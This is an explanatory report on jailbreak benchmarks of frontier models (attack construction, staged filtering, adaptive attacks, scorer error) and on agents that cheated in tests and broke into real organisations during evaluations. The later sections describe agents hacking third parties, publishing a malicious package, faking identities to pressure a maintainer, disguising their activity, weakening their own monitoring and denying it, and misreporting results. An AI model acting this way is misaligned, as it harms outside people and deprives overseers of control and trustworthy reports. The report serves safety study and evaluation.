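### Building 1,500 attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. The other 44 support the request, for instance by invoking a false authority, changing the form of the text or sending a fixed follow-up message. The researchers rewrote most of the techniques because companies tend to block the exact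 wording of well-known prompts. Each attack combines one carrying technique with a selection of supporting ones, which gives more than 100 million valid combinations.

FAR.AI tried 1,500 of them. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500, using the supports that tend to work in practice. Every model faced the same attacks, which weren't tailored to any particular model. The attacks were also static, meaning they didn't change in response to the model's replies.

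The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half state a harmful purpose more openly. This test set is better than the older ones that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, in which many of the "harmful" requests were fairly innocent.

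The researchers drafted the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. They also had to use open-weight models to rate the drafts, because closed models often refused. Jailbreaking V4-Pro doesn't take much skill. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* describes a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. The leaderboard covers only closed models, so its results don't extend to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

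### The three-stage filter

Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million prompts for the four models, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in stages, separately for each model and domain.

1. It ran each attack on eight requests from the domain. The attack went through if it worked on at least four.
2. It ran the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and kept those that worked on at least half.
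3. It ran the survivors on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

An attack that produced harmful answers to three of the first eight requests would therefore drop out and not appear in the headline figures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran", but this means only that no attack met the standard for a universal jailbreak. Each model received about 60,000 prompts in the first stage alone, and some of those prompts may have produced harmful answers.

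FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none. The automated scorer sometimes makes mistakes, but if GPT-5.6 Sol's answer really was harmful, the model failed under the any-input reading even without an attack.

### Results for the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
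| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,000) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,000) |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's attacks were far more efficient than the random ones, and 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but they mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93.

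Grok and Gemini did poorly except in biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert's attacks had produced ten for the older Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is therefore wrong to suggest that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every domain. All four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of FAR.AI's undisguised biology requests before the model wrote anything. Gemini's system blocked none of the undisguised requests about explosives or cyberattacks. The British institute had found the same unevenness within a single model.

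Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model could respond, so its result is mainly evidence about Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI's system blocked most plain requests about biology and cyberattacks but very few about chemistry, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result in chemistry must have depended more on the model's own refusals or on later checks.

FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so a program that refused everything would have tied for first. Fable 5 was certainly more useful than that, but its wide safety margin had stopped some professional testers from evaluating it. The leaderboard can't show how much of Fable 5's robustness came from refusing harmless requests.

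### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has turned this set of attacks into a pass-fail test called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model passes if no known or easily discovered combination of the techniques reliably gets it to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can pass without being secure, but that if it fails, its developer has left out protection that competitors already use.

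They recommend combining monitors that read the model's private reasoning, probes that check its internal signals, and independent filters on inputs and outputs. They also want developers to test jailbreaks in combination as well as singly, and to train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's. A monitor of the model's reasoning might catch a request that a text-only filter can miss because it is in code or spread over several messages.

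FAR.AI concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." That seems right for the attacks in this test, since two companies stopped all of them from becoming universal, using methods they have largely described in public. That choice may take sustained work, since Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. The conclusion also doesn't necessarily apply to the attacks FAR.AI left out.

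### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the average cost per universal jailbreak found by the random search. The search found 63, which implies a total of about $3,700. An attacker would also need FAR.AI's toolkit, or the time and skill to build something like it, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it is reliable:

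cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before success.

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and, if it looks promising, on about 100 more. The estimate also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness. With these changes, the estimated cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is $206, compared with $24 in FAR.AI's announcement. Cyber also goes from Grok's cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four in which random search broke Grok. The models' ranking stayed the same in every variation the researchers tried, so it is much more reliable than any single price.

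With no successes, the estimated cost per success would be infinite. FAR.AI instead gets its figure of $14,000 by assuming about three expected successes, the largest expected number that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. The figure depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it roughly tenfold. It is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay far less.

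### What finding nothing can prove

The 3/*n* rule for an agent's clean test runs applies here too. After 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 without a universal jailbreak, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. Out of 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks, though there may be none. If there are any, many would probably be slight variations on each other.

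About 6.3% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. By the same arithmetic, such attacks are at least 20 times rarer for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert's 500 attacks strengthen the result, although they were not a random sample and so don't allow as clean a calculation. Against Grok 4.5, they were about 12 times as likely to be universal as the random ones. If expertise helped as much against Fable 5, the failure of all 500 would suggest that fewer than about 0.05% of random combinations, or 50,000 attacks, are universal against it. But expertise may help less against a well-defended model, which would make this limit higher.

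These limits apply only to combinations of the 67 techniques. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which a program or person keeps changing the prompt in response to the model's replies, because running them for every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The excluded methods include the automated technique that Britain's AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

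There is direct evidence that this omission matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either, yet the British institute had found them for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards after those tests, but a clean leaderboard result probably doesn't rule out a jailbreak that a skilled team could find within a day.

FAR.AI tested only chat, with at most a few scripted follow-ups. Attackers have more ways to jailbreak an agent that can run code and read files, and British testers had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5 in longer agent tasks before its launch. The test was also slightly harder for the two strong models, because they ran at medium reasoning in the first stage while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

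### Jailbreaks that the scorer missed

The AI model GPT-5.4 mini classified answers as harmful or not. To check it, FAR.AI's red-teamers read 600 answers themselves. GPT-5.4 mini had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Misses on this scale make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the misses occur equally often for all attacks, an attack that truly works on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and it would have to work on about 98% to score 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

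The same scoring errors could have hidden universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the check provides some evidence that they didn't hide many. All the misses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where 58 of the 206 answers the scorer had rejected were real jailbreaks. The red-teamers also read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They first marked five as jailbreaks, but a second, blind reading overturned all five.

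With no successes among 200 answers, the true share for those models is probably below 1.5%. That rules out a large number of unnoticed successes, but it can't rule out a single excellent attack among 1,500. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are also older than the two models that withstood the attacks, and FAR.AI has no measured miss rate for the newer two.

### A program that rewrites each request

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, seems to contradict the leaderboard. Franco used an automated toolkit called HackAgent to attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, misinformation, cyberattacks and child safety.

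An open-weight model without safety training acted as the attacker, using four kinds of attack:

- In a tree search, it wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and developed them further.
- In iterative rewriting, it read each refusal and revised the prompt to get past it.
- In a persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, giving the target a reason to comply, and never saw the reply.
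- The fixed disguises were templates and encodings that didn't change at all.

Only the first two are adaptive. A panel of five AI judges from different companies then reviewed the apparent successes and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four judges agreed. The panel rejected many of these apparent successes, including more than two thirds of those from iterative rewriting.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
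| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative rewriting (only some categories) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Confirmed harmful answers in total | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |

The percentages are shares of attempts, where a whole tree search for one request counts as one attempt. The totals aren't comparable, because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four attacks. On those two, the combined success rates were 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1.

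The fixed disguises hardly ever worked, even though HackAgent made almost 47,000 attempts with them against each of the two older models. This agrees with FAR.AI's finding that Anthropic's models resist static attacks well. But the persuasion attack is also static by FAR.AI's definition, since it doesn't react to the target, and it was nearly as effective as the tree search against Fable 5.1. Even in the tree search, about half the successes against the two Fable models came at the first step. Writing a prompt specially for one request seems to help an attacker a good deal, even without long trial and error.

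### Did Fable 5.1 get worse?

The study found that the newer Fable 5.1 was about three times as easy to break as Fable 5, but the comparison is flawed because the two models faced different attackers. Franco used a newer attacker model in the later round because the first was no longer the strongest available. Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved all the attacks by a similar amount, whereas the success rate of persuasion rose 18-fold and that of the tree search less than twofold. Under the tree search, success on child-safety requests fell by almost half. This makes it likely that the model itself had changed. Still, the new attacker could be much better at persuasion in particular, and nobody has retested Fable 5 with it.

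Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 looks least robust if one or two judges are enough, but Fable 5.1 does if three or more must agree. The judges differed widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the answers that the panel reviewed, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 67%.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It returned some text in only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that did get a reply, the tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Fable 5's classifiers may well have caused the empty replies. That protection is real, because the request is stopped whichever part of the system stops it. But the figures suggest that the model behind the classifiers may be no harder to break by this method than Opus 4.8.

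### Why the two studies are compatible

FAR.AI counted the attack methods that reached its 75% success threshold, while Franco counted individual harmful answers. An attack that works on 5% of requests falls far below that threshold, but it can still produce hundreds of harmful answers if a program tries it thousands of times. The tree search also writes a new prompt for each request, so its successes may not give the attacker anything to reuse.

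Opus 4.8 is the clearest example because both studies tested it on cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. HackAgent got 289 confirmed harmful answers from it in the same domain, and iterative rewriting succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts. Opus 4.8 therefore failed under the any-input reading but passed FAR.AI's test under the universal-jailbreak reading.

The two studies agree more closely on Fable 5 than their headlines suggest. In the two attacks used on all three models, HackAgent obtained only four harmful cyber answers from Fable 5, or 0.3% of attempts. Most of the model's failures were in subjects that the leaderboard doesn't cover. Its worst subject was misinformation, where 22% of attempts succeeded. Franco had no separate category for chemical or biological weapons, so the study can't show whether adaptive attacks would have succeeded against Fable 5 there.

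Which result matters more depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs one piece of convincing propaganda can use a program that fails 19 times out of 20, but building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker attempting that would benefit much more from a method that keeps working. The program reduces that advantage because it can search for a new prompt at every step without expert help, although each search adds to the chance of a ban.

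Neither study establishes how useful the answers were. FAR.AI's scorer checked whether they were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that more capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, so they don't expect errors to protect the public. In Franco's study, about a fifth of the confirmed answers began with a refusal, warning or educational framing, then supplied the material anyway. One condemned emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics "to recognise". Franco reasonably counts this as a failure, because the user got what they asked for. But psychology books contain similar lists, so the answer may have added very little under the practical-help reading.

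### Figures for the newest models

By December 2026, OpenAI and Google had replaced the models that FAR.AI tested in July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets their successors to help with chemical or biological weapons. The tracker includes attacks that run over several messages.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
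| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

None of the three is immune, but these rates are for individual attempts and don't show whether any one attack works across most requests, so they can't confirm or overturn FAR.AI's result. OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, though by a factor of two to four at most. All three did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas biology was the best-protected domain in FAR.AI's test. The difference could come from the attacks or the requests as easily as from the models.

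Gray Swan also held a public contest from 16 to 27 November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of these attempts broke a model. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. If the attempts were spread evenly, even Terra would have failed several hundred times. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, so the low average rate includes attempts by a majority who didn't know how.

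On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which addresses the leaderboard's failure to measure over-refusal. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. It credits models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to the refusals. One of the public tests builds on FORTRESS, which covers weapons, terrorism and crime. According to Scale Labs, FORTRESS also scores harmful help and over-refusal separately, and a good model scores low on both.

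If the index were a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds and answering harmless ones counted for one third, a program that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 96, even though it helped with one harmful request in 100. A high score is therefore a reason to prefer a model, but it doesn't mean the model never fails.

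The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks later. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers, as a determined attacker could. A closed model may therefore score higher than an open one because of the classifiers in its developer's service.

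## Cheating and break-ins by agents that nobody attacked

The failures described so far all involved someone asking for harm, openly or in disguise. Agents also break rules while working on a task for an honest user, and in 2026 several did so on other people's computers. The mildest form is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by meeting the measure of success without doing the work as intended.

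### How training can reward cheating

Suppose a user asks an agent for a program that gives the day of the week for any date, and supplies five tests. The agent could write a program that recognises the five test dates and returns stored answers. That program would pass every test but be useless for any other date.

Training can produce this habit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and the training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. But the software scores only what the developer thought to measure. Say an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 20% of the time, while stored answers pass 90% of the time. If a pass earns one point, cheating earns 0.9 points on average and honest work earns 0.2. Now add a checker that spots a share *d* of the cheats and gives them nothing. Cheating still pays better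 as long as

0.9 × (1 − *d*) > 0.2,

so the checker has to catch about 78% of cheats before honest work scores higher. If the task is impossible, honest work never scores, and any cheat that sometimes succeeds does better.

For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched its training records for related behaviour. Depending on the stage of training, Claude Mythos 5 recognised a rule and then argued its way round it in 1.7% to 3.4% of episodes. The most common excuse, used in 42% of those episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check. This behaviour did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the scoring didn't directly encourage these excuses and that the simple account above is at best part of the explanation.

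### Five models in British hacking tests

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often models cheated in its tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. A model can cheat in this sense without meaning to deceive anyone.

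In these tests, an agent has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The agent is supposed to break into the target, but it isn't allowed to get the flag any other way. Without being prompted to, agents cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking the machine they were running on, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer.

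Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that each model had 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A separate language model read the full record of each run and flagged cheating. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower limits.

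Even a model that rarely cheats will probably do so at least once in 475 runs, so the rates are more informative than the fact that all five cheated. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. AISI found no sign that more capable models cheat more or less, and it attributes the differences largely to how each company trains its models.

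Constantin writes that most of the models would not admit doing anything wrong. AISI's finding is a little weaker. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but described it as allowed, and AISI says they may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check.

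Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. AISI often found no mention of the cheating in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In other cases, the chain of thought included a question about whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

The most extreme case came from a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

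Undetected cheating also distorts test results, because a model that steals the answer looks more capable than it is. AISI therefore checks its published results by hand. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

### From under 1% to over 60%

AISI asks agents to hack in its tests, which may make rule-breaking more likely. Gray Swan instead measures cheating on ordinary tasks. Its December 2026 figures are averages across 25 scenarios, and the table shows seven of the models.

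| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread within Google's models alone is almost eightfold, so high rates of cheating are not an unavoidable cost of building agents.

An average can hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a similar pattern on a different benchmark. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most test environments, but cheated often enough in two to bring the average to about 10%. Some of those cases looked like grading errors at first because the model's account of its work was so convincing.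 Closer inspection showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code.

### Break-ins at real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the models as acting autonomously during safety testing.

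The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and reported a fourth incident in September. All four incidents happened in flag-finding exercises that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

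- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked the company, and in one of these it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
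- An unreleased research model lost access to its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It broke into unrelated systems nearby, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it ended up in a stranger's system.

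AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, in ten of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but said that in several cases this was only because individual people had been vigilant.

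Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

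### Honest mistake or recklessness?

In July, Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as errors in the set-up. It had told the models they were in a simulation, and they had treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view of the Hugging Face breach in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describing it as more a story about containment than about an attacker.

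In September, Anthropic partly withdrew its explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now attributes the behavior to two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. The best evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run.

Anthropic's researchers first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs at only 1% of its steps. It usually explained them away, and when security scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

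The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model committed itself to the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, it should have attacked less often once it had doubts, so this doesn't look like an honest mistake.

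Mythos 5 dropped its plan when an inserted line stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when placed three steps earlier. The model's next step seems to have depended largely on what it was already doing.

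Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When the researchers questioned it during its attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading pages. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. Because a short instruction had such a large effect, this failure looks easier to prevent than Mythos 5's.

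The set-up clearly contributed to all these incidents. Without an internet connection, the Claude models couldn't have reached anyone. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, had not told the agents to avoid real people, and had mistakenly led some of them to think they couldn't solve the task by permitted means. But AISI reports that in some runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. A faulty exercise can explain why an agent looked elsewhere for a solution, but not why it invented people to deceive a stranger.

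The agents' intent is the most disputed part of these incidents. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model pursued goals of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. In AISI's incident, however, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI regards this deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and says it can't be certain when the agent understood its actions were real.

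AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation but didn't fully settle the matter. Mythos 5 frequently wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

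Anthropic also looked at Mythos 5's internal signals. At 19% of the steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, one tool's description of those signals suggested that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The experiments are much stronger evidence that the model was reckless than that it deliberately lied. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it published the main transcript and has given METR access to staff and records for an independent review.

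OpenAI has been less certain about some of its cases. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that on 20 October the company described two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" persistence taken too far, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

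### Does cheating lead to break-ins?

Reward hacking and break-ins may have a common cause. An agent that learns to cheat on tests during training might also break out of its sandbox, the closed environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic tested this idea with a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agent could get the flag only by stealing credentials and breaking into a simulated Hugging Face.

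None of the eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that training on flawed tasks can make a model more willing to break into systems. It doesn't show that such training caused what happened at OpenAI or what Mythos 5 did elsewhere. Mythos 5 never attacked in this scenario. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox, but has not confirmed a root cause.

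Customers normally have more protection than the testers did. Anthropic calculated that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A second safeguard, which checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent before they happen, would have stopped two. A third, a monitor that checks records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

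### Better results from newer models

Anthropic's later models do better on several tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

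Anthropic's September assessment compares more models on two other simulations. In the first, agents were given a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In the second, agents did ordinary programming work that they could finish only by crossing their sandbox boundary.

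| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox became steadily rarer, except with Mythos 5. There was less progress in the hacking exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so part of the improvement is just a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad result. The absolute rates are probably overestimates, because the program running these simulations is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

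Anthropic believes that removing exploitable tasks from its training and adding new training aimed at good conduct both helped. But in September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

### Models that suspect a test

A fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Mythos 5.2 is much better behaved, or that it has more evaluation awareness, the ability to notice when it is being tested. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that this ability can let a model present itself in testing as safer and more cooperative than it is.

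Newer models often think about whether they are being tested. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs when AISI tested it before release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. The test measures

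*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

One measured rate is compatible with very different behaviour in real use. Suppose that *s* is 96% and the measured rate is 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference, *b* is also 3.1%, but if the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, *b* could be as high as 78%. This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and considering a possibility is not the same as believing it.

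Researchers can narrow the range by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. On one task designed to tempt agents into cheating, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The newer model cheated less in both cases, but its advantage was much larger with the line. It cheated about three fifths as often as the older model without the line and less than one seventh as often with it.

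The experiment was small, and peralice calls the results tentative. A model may also suspect a test without any hint, so even the 34% could be too low. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as bait. In peralice's view, the model exploits weak grading and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

Anthropic has some evidence that such suspicions affect what its models do. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal signals, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the models' behaviour,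 or in which direction.

A model that thinks someone is grading its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it expects no real victims. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful only in runs where they had called the environment simulated, which it was. The rates of 31% and 33% could therefore overstate the danger in real use.

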